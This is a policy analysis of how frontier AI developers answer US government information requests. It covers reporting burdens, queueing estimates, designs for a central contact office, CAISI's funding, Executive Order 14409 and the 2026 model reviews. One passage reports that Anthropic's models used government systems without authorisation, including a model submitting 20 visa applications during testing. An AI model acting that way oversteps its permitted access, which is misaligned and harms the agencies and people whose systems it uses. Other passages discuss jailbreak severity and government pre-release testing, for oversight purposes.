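Lawyers and security staff then review the draft. The lawyers check whether it is accurate, whether it breaks an agreement with another agency, and whether a plaintiff could use it against the company. The security staff consider whether its details would help an attacker, and choose how to send it. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, companies would submit their notifications by email. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, objected that even an encrypted attachment is at risk if the password follows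 in a separate email and an attacker gets into the inbox. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposal but also suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

The two reviews can run at the same time, which may save several days. But each reviewer may remove details until the answer contains only the statement that the model "showed some capability". CISA will then ask again, and the process will start over. A company can reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to suggest a replacement for anything they delete.

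A call and a written answer work best together. On a call, CISA can ask how closely the simulated network resembled a real one. The written answer can state which offices may see the figures. Someone from the company should take notes, mainly to record promises. A researcher may mention that the team is rerunning the test and offer to send the new result. If nobody writes this down and the researcher moves to another project, CISA may conclude a month later that the company is hiding something. Each promise needs a named person and a date in the log.

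Follow-up questions can take longer to answer than the original ones. Under the 2024 proposal, a company that reported a large training run or computing cluster would have received a list of questions and had 30 days to answer them. If the Bureau of Industry and Security found the answers incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to resubmit them, and the bureau could have sent them back repeatedly. The company would have had seven days to answer clarifying questions, though it could have asked for more time.

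Finally, the team files the answer as sent, with a list of who approved it and who received it. This record matters most when an answer turns out to be wrong. If the researcher later finds a bug in the test, the company has to know which officials are still relying on the old figure.

Companies also need this system to disclose information that nobody has requested. In late September 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that on 8 October the company told the State Department about 20 visa applications that one of its models had submitted during testing. Anthropic also informed the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, and published a report late on 9 October.

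The task force responded that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". It did not say what would happen to a company that did not comply. Anthropic's public report gave no details about the State Department incident, but a department official told reporters how many applications the model had submitted and when. A company should therefore expect people to compare its public account with what it has told officials privately.

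### Evidence on the burden

No developer appears to have published a count of the requests it receives or a survey of the hours its staff spend on them. Public remarks by company leaders don't help much. After OpenAI's negotiations with the government over GPT-5.6, Altman called the process "very productive" and said the company would learn from its "first time through it". This is weak evidence that the work was light, because a company has good reason not to criticise officials who may influence its next release. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) instead described a scramble behind the scenes, in which companies negotiated with many agencies that were sometimes at odds. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" for the leading developers and the country.

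The best available estimate comes from the 2024 proposal, which relied on the Defense Production Act and never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cover at most 15 companies and that their reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is an average of 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Each quarterly report would take about 83 hours. Because the rule might cover fewer than 15 companies, 333 hours is the minimum average, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called it the maximum. With ten companies, the average would be 500 hours.

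Industry groups thought the estimate was too low. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA agreed, citing its members' experience, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce after surveying its members. None of the three offered a figure. They also had a reason to make the burden sound heavy, because they wanted the department to require reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer follow-up questions.

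Some of their complaints are still convincing. SIIA worried about duplication because the European Union was drafting its own requirements, and asked the bureau to align its questions with foreign ones. CCIA wanted a company to be able to simply report that its models and clusters hadn't changed. The bureau promised this in its explanation of the rule, but the draft regulation clearly provided a short form only for companies with no reportable activity. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that the bureau's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so the bureau could have added questions later and increased the hours needed to respond.

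The Center for AI Policy agreed with the bureau that the costs were minimal compared with those of developing large models. That is surely right about money, since a company would pay only about $1 million a year even if the work took ten times as many hours as estimated, at $300 an hour. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was also worried about the time of technical experts, which is harder to buy.

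Charnock and colleagues did not measure what their proposed reports on internal models would cost. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide how to report on them. Later reports should take less effort because they can reuse existing test results and safety documents. They warn that requiring a report after every significant change would be more informative than a fixed schedule but could strain a company's staff.

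All these estimates concern regular written reports. A briefing may take far less time, and a subpoena far more.

### An illustrative year of requests

A simple calculation shows what coordination might save. Every number in it is an assumption. Imagine that ten agencies each send a developer one request a quarter, and that each answer takes 30 hours of staff time. If the company handles every request separately, it spends:

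10 agencies × 4 requests × 30 hours = 1,200 hours a year

Now suppose that 60% of the content is the same for all ten agencies, such as the description of the model and the main test results. The company prepares this shared part once a quarter, which takes 18 hours, and spends the other 12 hours of each request on what that agency alone wants to know. It also spends 10 hours a quarter on liaison, agreeing with the agencies what the shared part should cover. The yearly total is now:

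- shared material: 4 × 18 = 72 hours
- material for individual agencies: 40 × 12 = 480 hours
- liaison: 4 × 10 = 40 hours

That makes 592 hours, about half as many as before.

Coordination would save time overall even with much less overlap. Let *p* be the share of each answer that overlaps. Each quarter the company writes 30*p* hours' worth of material once instead of ten times, so it saves 9 × 30*p*, or 270*p* hours. The company breaks even when this saving equals the 10 hours of liaison, at *p* = 10/270, or about 4%.

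The threshold is this low because ten agencies share the material and liaison takes the company little time. With only two agencies, the overlap would have to reach 33%. If ten agencies argued so much about the wording that liaison took the company 100 hours a quarter, the threshold would be 37%. The calculation leaves out the time the agencies themselves spend agreeing on questions.

### Why delay matters more than hours

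The 608 hours saved are roughly a third of one employee's working year, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. The effect on waiting times is much larger.

Suppose 40% of the work needs scarce experts, such as the researcher who ran the test or the engineer who protects the model weights. Between them, these experts can spare 10 hours a week, or 520 hours a year. Separate requests would take 480 of those hours (92%), while coordinated requests would take 237 (46%).

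At 92% the experts can just about keep up on average, but requests don't arrive evenly. When three come in at once, the experts have so little spare time that they may still be working through them when the next batch arrives. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before work on a request begins is

load / (1 − load)

multiplied by the average length of a job. At a load of 92% the wait is 12 times the length of a job, and at 46% it is 0.8 times. The table adds a case with less overlap.

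| | Separate answers | 30% overlap | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff hours a year | 1,200 | 916 | 592 |
| Expert hours a year | 480 | 366 | 237 |
| Experts' load | 92% | 70% | 46% |
| Average wait, in job lengths | 12 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Each separate request needs 12 expert hours, which take just over a week at 10 hours a week, so a wait of 12 job lengths is about 14 weeks. CISA needed its figure within two weeks. At 60% overlap, the wait would be about a week if jobs took as long as before, and less than that because they would be shorter.

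In the model, the experts work as one team, take requests in order of arrival and can all do every job. Requests arrive at random and vary widely in how long they take. If every job took the same time, both waits would be half as long, so coordination would still shorten the wait by the same proportion. If requests came in bunches, as they did after the Hugging Face incident, the waits would be longer. The 12 is a long-run average. A team that began with an empty queue would need several years of steady demand to reach it, so its waits in the first year would be shorter than the table suggests.

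A company can answer an urgent request ahead of the others. CISA might then get its number in a few days, but the other agencies would wait longer and the experts would have just as much work to do.

The result depends most on which parts of the answers overlap. In the example, 18 of the 30 hours are shared and 18 don't need an expert. If the shared part were all background that the policy team could write alone, these would be the same 18 hours, and coordination would still halve the total but leave the experts' load at 92%. Agencies that want faster answers should therefore agree first on the technical questions, such as which version of a model they mean and what counts as a successful attack, because a common cover letter would save only the policy team's time.

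If each request took 83 hours, like one of the quarterly reports in the 2024 proposal, the experts would face about 629 hours of work a year even with 60% overlap. They have only 520 hours available, so the queue would keep growing unless the agencies asked less often or asked for less.

### Can the companies simply hire more people?

Frontier AI developers are rich, and a company with as much money as Anthropic can afford a few more people to answer the government's questions. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to its share filing, as cited in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It was already expanding its Washington office in the spring of 2026 under its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, a former White House official, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*.

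The objection is right about much of the work. A company can hire policy staff and project managers within months, and outside lawyers within days. These people can log requests, check earlier answers, write drafts and follow up on promises. The company's own AI models can search old answers and produce a first draft, though a person still has to vouch for the figures. The company has no good excuse if officials wait a month because nobody logged their email.

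Spending more money does less to relieve the experts' workload. Only a few people ran the test on an unreleased model and know which results to distrust. A new researcher would first have to learn this from them, which would add to their work for a while. Some answers also need someone with a security clearance, and the company can't hurry the government's background checks. Senior executives have to approve the most sensitive answers themselves. For questions about protecting model weights, bringing in more people also raises the risk of a leak, because each of them learns how the protection works.

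A company could instead give its existing experts more time for requests. In the example, another 520 hours a year would cut their load to 46%, the same level as coordination with 60% overlap. That is only about a quarter of one full-time job, so if officials wait months for a briefing, the delay is partly the company's choice. But these experts also test models for dangerous capabilities, and they would have less time to test the next model.

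## Giving one government office the job of asking

Governments could reduce the burden on these experts by sending companies fewer questions. The usual proposal is a single point of contact, one office meant to handle all of a company's dealings with a government on a given subject. OpenAI has asked for one, think tanks have designed versions of it, and the Commerce Department announced one in June 2025. But people use the phrase for at least four different jobs, and an office that does one of them well may be unable to do the others.

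### Four jobs for a contact office

Suppose again that CISA wants to know how often an unreleased model broke into a simulated company network.

Two or three people could run a directory without any special authority. They would keep a current list of the right person to contact at each company and forward any email that goes to the wrong place. This would save CISA some searching and help the company confirm that the sender is genuine, but the company would still have to answer every question from every agency.

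A gatekeeper would read CISA's question first and decide whether CISA may send it. If CAISI had already asked the same thing, the gatekeeper would refer CISA to CAISI instead. This can reduce the number of requests, but only if other agencies have to obey the gatekeeper, which in practice requires an order from the president. The gatekeeper also needs a deadline. If it took ten days to approve a question, CISA would have four days left to get its answer.

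A collector would ask the developer directly, once, and share the answer with every agency that needed it. It would need permission to share the answers, secure systems to store them, and agreement among the agencies about what to ask. If it sent the same questionnaire to all the leading developers, it might also have to wait for clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

An expert body would tell CISA what the developer's answer means. If the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the body's scientists could judge whether the simulated network resembled a power company's. They might have run a similar test themselves, in which case CISA wouldn't need to ask the developer. This role saves each agency from hiring its own specialists, but it is the most expensive one because it requires scientists, computing power, security clearances and access to the models.

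The earlier example, in which ten agencies each send a developer four requests a year, shows roughly how much the choice matters to the company. If the gatekeeper turns away one request in five because another agency already has the answer, the developer receives 32 requests a year instead of 40.

| Type of office | Company's staff hours a year | Experts' load | Average wait, in job lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
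| Directory | 1,200 | 92% | 12 |
| Gatekeeper | 960 | 74% | 2.8 |
| Collector, with 60% overlap | 592 | 46% | 0.8 |

Turning away a fifth of the requests cuts the average wait from about 14 weeks to between three and four, because the experts were working so close to capacity. An expert body that could answer one request in five from its own tests would help the company just as much. The directory doesn't change any of the figures in the table, so a company that asks for a single contact and gets a directory will probably be disappointed.

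### Testing agreements and a taskforce

The American office, CAISI, started as an expert body. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums that let it test their models before release. Egan and colleagues found that other developers were less forthcoming, or at least less clear. xAI had also signed a memorandum with the government, but the documents that xAI and Google published with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government. An office that has firm agreements with only some developers can't collect answers from all of them.

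In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired the group, and the first members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA
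- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part in TRAINS. Members develop and run tests together and assess national security risks, which gives CISA and the NSA a regular place to find out what CAISI already knows. But TRAINS coordinates testing rather than briefing requests, so a member can still ask OpenAI for its own briefing.

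### The "front door"

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a broader arrangement in its comments on the administration's planned AI strategy (Lehane, 2025). Companies would have a single "front door" to the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department, perhaps through a remade AI Safety Institute, and drawing on experts from the security and economic agencies. Companies that volunteered to take part would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures already that year and acknowledged that only Congress could override state law.

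This plan was mostly about how companies would gain access to government. Lehane did not propose that agencies stop approaching companies directly, so the Treasury could still have sent its own questions. OpenAI also wanted a lot in return. If Congress had accepted its terms, officials might have gained a voluntary source of information but lost the compulsory reports under California's SB 53, which became law later that year.

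In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the institute into CAISI and gave it a narrower version of the role. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government "to facilitate testing and collaborative research" on commercial AI systems. That description clearly covers a question about a cyber test, but probably not one about how many employees can copy a model's weights or how much computing power a company plans to buy.

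The mandate has other limits. CAISI's role is "primary", which leaves room for other offices. It leads unclassified evaluations, so a question that depends on nuclear secrets has to go elsewhere. It must coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, but the statement gives it no authority over them. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which may make a foreign regulator reluctant to rely on it.

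The AI Action Plan, which the White House published the following month, put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It also gave related work to other agencies. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) explains that Homeland Security shares the task of protecting critical infrastructure, and that the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies help gather information on foreign AI projects. A company could therefore expect several of these agencies to keep contacting it. CAISI's mandate has barely changed since. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the centre under its 2026 name, differs mainly in using "SI" instead of "AI".

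CAISI did produce results in its narrower role. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced in September that the centre and UK AISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems. Egan and colleagues add that both companies said this work exposed weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). These are the participants' own accounts, but they suggest one reason why a company might prefer to deal with an expert office, which can find weaknesses that a directory could not.

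By October OpenAI evidently thought that CAISI was not yet equipped to be the front door. Lehane (2025) asked the White House science office to prepare CAISI for that role and make it the hub for evaluation, intelligence and coordination between agencies. The request included more staff who understood frontier models, an annual report on CAISI's tests and partnerships, and an exemption from public-records law for sensitive technical data. Lehane also wanted CAISI to work with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and again suggested protecting companies that cooperated from state laws. None of these proposals would have required an agency to check with CAISI before writing to a company.

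### A coordinator for reports of dangerous capabilities

A more detailed design dates from June 2024. Its designers interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and non-profit groups. They borrowed the basic idea from cybersecurity, where a person who finds a flaw in a program can report it privately, so that others have time to fix it before the public hears about it. The AI version would work like this:

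1. Someone finds that a model has a dangerous capability. This will usually be the developer, but it could be an outside tester, a government scientist or an independent researcher.
2. The finder sends a standard form to a government coordinator. It identifies the model and gives the tests, their results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing system.
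3. The coordinator works out what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is.
4. It passes the report to a working group under the agency best placed to respond. CISA would lead on cyberattacks, the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons and the Department of Health and Human Services on biological ones. The coordinator would keep cases that no agency owns, such as a model that can spread copies of itself.
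5. The working group checks the finding and prepares a defence. It alerts the president and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, if hundreds of people could die.

The designers imagine a developer that discovers, partway through training, that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, which confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens its security, and federal agencies use the model to find and fix weaknesses. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, the state can do little damage with it. Every step succeeds in this scenario, but it shows what the government would gain from learning about such capabilities early.

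The coordinator collects reports that companies submit without being asked. Agencies receive each report together, so CISA and the Treasury wouldn't each have to request it.

Deciding what to report is difficult. Many of the experts complained, unprompted, that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies may report almost everything if they fear punishment for staying silent, or very little if they doubt their legal protection. Even a simple scale can mislead, since one official might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. The designers therefore wanted NIST to work with developers on common terms and thresholds. Some experts also worried about capabilities that improve slightly with each model, because no single improvement may seem worth reporting.

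The plan left the choice of agency to Congress. One candidate, CISA, already runs a system for sharing warnings about cyberattacks. Another, the AI Safety Institute, knew more about AI models, and companies might speak more freely to it because its parent, NIST, isn't a regulator. The Energy Department and the Bureau of Industry and Security were also candidates.

Wherever it was placed, the office would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most from five to ten companies. That is 7 to 67 reports per employee each year. At the upper end, staff would have time to sort reports but not investigate them, which is why the working groups are so important.

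### CAISI beside a White House working group

Egan and colleagues propose dividing the work between two bodies. CAISI would become the lead agency for AI risks. It would test models, explain the results to the rest of the government and manage relations with developers, while other agencies kept their own specialists. A new working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, would decide what to do with the information. Its members would come from intelligence, defence, homeland security, law enforcement and the regulators.

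The model for this arrangement is the Cyber Response Group, which has brought together senior security officials since 2016. It meets regularly, so its members already know one another when a crisis begins. In a serious incident it can set up a smaller team to run the response, as it did after the SolarWinds breach of 2020, when hackers got into government networks through widely used software. Egan and colleagues also cite the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which concluded that the government had the intelligence it needed but kept it in separate agencies.

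The AI group would prepare playbooks that set out which legal powers the government could use in each kind of emergency and whom officials should alert. It would also report to Congress, every three months at first. Those reports might save companies some work, because a senator who has just read one may not need to send the companies a letter.

This arrangement makes up for CAISI's lack of authority. A centre inside the Commerce Department can't make the NSA wait for an answer, but a senior official at the National Security Council might persuade it to. The playbooks would still need a rule for deciding which agency contacts a company when several, such as CISA, the NSA and the Treasury, want the same test result after a meeting.

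### What CAISI can afford

Egan and colleagues estimate that an adequate CAISI would cost $59.2 million a year. That includes $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The staff would include 35 specialists in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, 20 evaluation scientists and 10 people to protect information. Another ten would handle relations with companies, other agencies and foreign governments, at a cost of $3.4 million, or about 6% of the total. Most of the budget would go toward understanding the information companies provide.

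The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a higher estimate in 2026, finding that CAISI would need up to $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Both estimates assume that each employee costs around $350,000, including benefits and overheads, so the gap comes mainly from staff numbers. IFP's assumptions imply a staff of roughly 180. IFP also estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million. This version could run basic tests, but its staff would have little time for companies or foreign partners.

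CAISI had about $15 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was that year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. The $15 million would pay for about 43 people at $350,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

| Office or proposal | Money a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator in the 2024 plan | $8 million | 15 people to receive and route reports |
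| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | $15 million | At most about 43 people |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | Basic tests and standards |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing and more work on Chinese models |
| Egan and colleagues' plan | $59.2 million | 100 people and substantial outside work |
| IFP's full version | $84 million | Roughly 180 people |
| UK AISI in fiscal 2026 | $88 million | The existing British institute |

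Britain therefore spends almost six times as much as the United States on its institute. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the ratio at about ten to one, which is close to the result without the loan. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share of total government spending. That comparison is less useful, because the number of frontier models to test doesn't depend on a country's size.

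Both think tanks want Congress to spend more, and so do people with less reason to exaggerate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His own bill, H.R. 9363, would provide only $20 million. The House science committee advanced it unanimously, FedScoop reported.

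Staffing is a constraint as well as money. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid job in NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 paid $164,000, while OpenAI offered its evaluators between $200,000 and $370,000 plus shares. In 2025, the trade publication CIO Dive noted concerns about NIST's capacity after proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff. Axios reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job. At the end of September, the team that manages the centre's agreements with developers was not hiring, according to NIST (2026).

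On these figures, CAISI could easily afford a directory. It could probably also afford the $8 million coordinator, but that would leave only $7 million for testing models. Without its own tests, CAISI would have less to tell the agencies that came to it. IFP says that policymakers already get few briefings from inside the government because there aren't enough experts to give them, and that those briefings tend to be general.

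### Bottlenecks, lost questions and agencies that ask anyway

An agency has good reasons to be wary of a central office even if Congress funds it properly. The most obvious is delay, because the office has its own queue. Suppose its staff are busy 90% of the time and need one working day for each request. The same formula as before gives an average wait of nine working days before anyone starts on a request. CISA needed its figure within two weeks, so the company would have almost no time to reply.

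The 2024 plan avoids this by treating the coordinator as a minimum, so an official who already knows the right person at a company can still call that person. A gatekeeper could get a similar result with a time limit. If the gatekeeper hasn't replied within, say, three working days, the agency may ask the company directly and send the gatekeeper a copy. Some duplicate requests would get through, but answering one takes the company perhaps 30 hours, while a late warning to power companies could do far more harm.

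A central office may also leave out the important part of a question when passing it on. Suppose a nuclear weapons specialist wants to know whether a model can help with one step in building a bomb. The specialist may be unable to show the full question to an official who lacks the right clearance. That official might then ask the company about "nuclear risks" and get a general answer. It helps to pass on the specialist's exact words when they aren't secret, and to let the specialist join the call.

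Sometimes it is better for an agency to bypass the office. The National Nuclear Security Administration already works directly with Anthropic, and putting another office between them would add little. The office is most useful for collecting what nearly every agency wants to know, such as the release date, the model version and the main test results.

The hardest problem is that the office can't stop others from asking. All seven requests that OpenAI received after the Hugging Face incident came from members of Congress or state attorneys general, so a federal gatekeeper would not have blocked any of them, even if every department had obeyed it. A collector might have done better, because it could have given Congress an early account of the incident and shown members which questions remained open. Some members would still have written to OpenAI, since they wanted to hold the company responsible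 as well as learn what had happened.

CAISI's position is uncertain even within the executive branch. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports in June that the centre had received orders to stop publishing its test findings, shortly after an executive order gave new AI work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. H.R. 9363 would make the centre harder to abolish by requiring the Commerce Department to establish it within NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation, within 60 days of the bill becoming law (House Science Committee, 2026). A permanent centre would still depend on other agencies' willingness to use it.

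CAISI could keep a log of which agency has asked which developer about which model, and let other agencies search it before they write to a developer. This would help without giving CAISI power over anyone. The log would have to leave out classified questions, and some agencies would forget to add their requests. But if the NSA had asked about a test a month earlier, CISA could find that out in a few minutes and call the NSA before asking the developer about the same test.

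## How agencies divided the work in the 2026 model reviews

In 2026 the US government had to review several powerful models, but no office had the authority to make the others wait. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. By August the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and at least three White House offices each helped decide what developers should show the government before a release.

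| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and removes the notice a few days later |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models are available again |
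| 8 July | The administration gives OpenAI the go-ahead for a wide release |
| 1 August | Deadline for the order's voluntary framework |

### The deleted notice

The agreements of 5 May let CAISI test the three companies' models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its older memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it now had terms with five leading developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, which let testers see what the models could do without restrictions. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS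 taskforce.

An agency with a question about one of these models therefore had an obvious place to start. But Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reported that within days CAISI's staff were told to take the page down and given no explanation. CNN's Hadas Gold later reported the reason in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The White House had told CAISI that the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies.

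Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Deleting a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, but a company that had just signed one had reason to wonder whether CAISI still had the White House's support. Keeping CAISI out of the meetings probably did more harm, because other agencies then had to learn about its evaluations in other ways, such as asking the developers.

Officials had not yet agreed on what they wanted. Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, said future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was among those who quickly played this down. A technology industry source told Axios that people in government were also fighting over whether testing belonged with the Commerce Department or the national security agencies.

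### What Executive Order 14409 assigned to whom

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), partly settled how agencies would divide the work. It assigns the work that involves developers as follows.

| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws, section 2(d) | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
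| Classified test of models' cyber capabilities, section 3(a) | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the Commerce Department, through NIST |
| Voluntary framework for developers, section 3(b) | Treasury, NSA, CISA | The same as for the classified test |
| Deciding whether a model is covered, section 3(a) | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, director of CISA, and others in the defence department as appropriate |

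A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set using the classified test. The order concerns only these capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. CAISI's parent, NIST, has a consulting role on the test and the framework, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST about a particular model. The government's most experienced testers of AI models therefore have no guaranteed say in which models the process covers. The director doesn't have to consult the Treasury about a particular model either, although the Treasury comes first among the three leaders.

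The framework is meant to let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It is also meant to let them give the government access to a covered model, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early, particularly to protect critical infrastructure.

The order allows the government up to 30 days of access before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. News reports often describe this simply as up to 30 days before release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. A company could also offer only a week and still be within the terms. An earlier draft would have allowed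 up to 90 days.

The clearinghouse, by contrast, is supposed to prevent organisations from duplicating each other's scans for software flaws, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which patches should go out first. A developer whose model finds a flaw in widely used banking software could report it there. But the clearinghouse deals with flaws in other people's software, so an agency that wanted information about the model itself would have to get it elsewhere.

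Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3 but leaves their powers under other laws intact, as Anthropic's case showed ten days later.

### Where a company would still face several offices

Four offices could seek information from the developer whose model broke into a simulated company network in 9 of 20 attempts. The NSA needs the test result to decide whether the model is covered. CAISI may want it under its own agreement with the company. CISA, which the order also directs to help utilities and rural hospitals get AI tools for defence, needs to know how useful the model would be to them. The Treasury will want to know what the model could do to banks. The order doesn't require any of these offices to collect the information for the others. The framework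 might, but it was not due for another two months.

On 5 June, Trump signed a related memorandum that brought in more officials. It directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company's security staff could therefore be dealing with four more government teams while its researchers were answering questions about the model.

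The Congressional Research Service also found that the order left technical roles and funding unclear. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Companies that took part might face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, two subjects that the 2024 plan for a reporting coordinator excluded from its reports.

### The export controls on Anthropic

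On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones. Both were available again on 1 July.

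The executive order came before these controls, although CNN's account places it after them. The administration had already decided which agencies should review models, and then acted through a department that has only a consulting role in that process. The framework didn't exist yet, which partly excuses this choice. CNN's sequence would make the order look like an attempt to replace an improvised response with a proper process.

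The concern also reached the government by an odd route. Amazon had found a safety problem in Anthropic's models and took it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quoted a source who said companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent as "a sober actor", which may be why Amazon went to him. After the controls took effect, Lutnick was at the G7 summit discussing wider access to advanced models, while CAISI director Chris Fall and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross both held technical meetings in Washington.

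Anthropic's engineers may have had to explain the same problem in both sets of meetings. No public record shows whether the two offices shared their notes.

### No shared scale for safeguard failures

Amazon was concerned about jailbreaking. The result of a jailbreak could be anything from a rude joke to a working cyberattack, but Axios reported that industry and government had not agreed on how severe one had to be to raise an alarm. A source familiar with the dispute thought a standard way to assess severity might have made the export controls unnecessary.

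It's easy to see how people could talk past each other. Suppose a jailbreak works in 2% of attempts. The company calls it unreliable. An official replies that an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

(This assumes that the attempts are independent.) Both descriptions are correct, but a cabinet secretary who hears only one could easily end up too relaxed or too worried.

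A useful scale for jailbreaks would record how often a jailbreak works, how much skill it takes, how quickly the company can fix it and, most importantly, what an attacker gains that free tools don't already provide. Security specialists have long graded software flaws from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. With a similar scale for jailbreaks, Amazon could have sent the same graded report to the Treasury, CAISI and Cairncross's office, and all three would at least have started from the same facts.

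Even with a scale, officials would still have had to decide what to do next. Two officials can agree that a jailbreak rates 7 out of 10 and still disagree about whether that justifies taking a model away from the hospitals and banks that use it to find their own weaknesses. The claim that a scale could have prevented the controls also comes from one anonymous source. But agreeing on a scale takes little effort, and agencies could do it without first deciding which of them is in charge.

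### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and they asked it to start with a small release. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post because OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* records that the go-ahead for a wider release came on 8 July.

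PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reports that the White House science office and ONCD were involved. Neither office leads the review process in the executive order.

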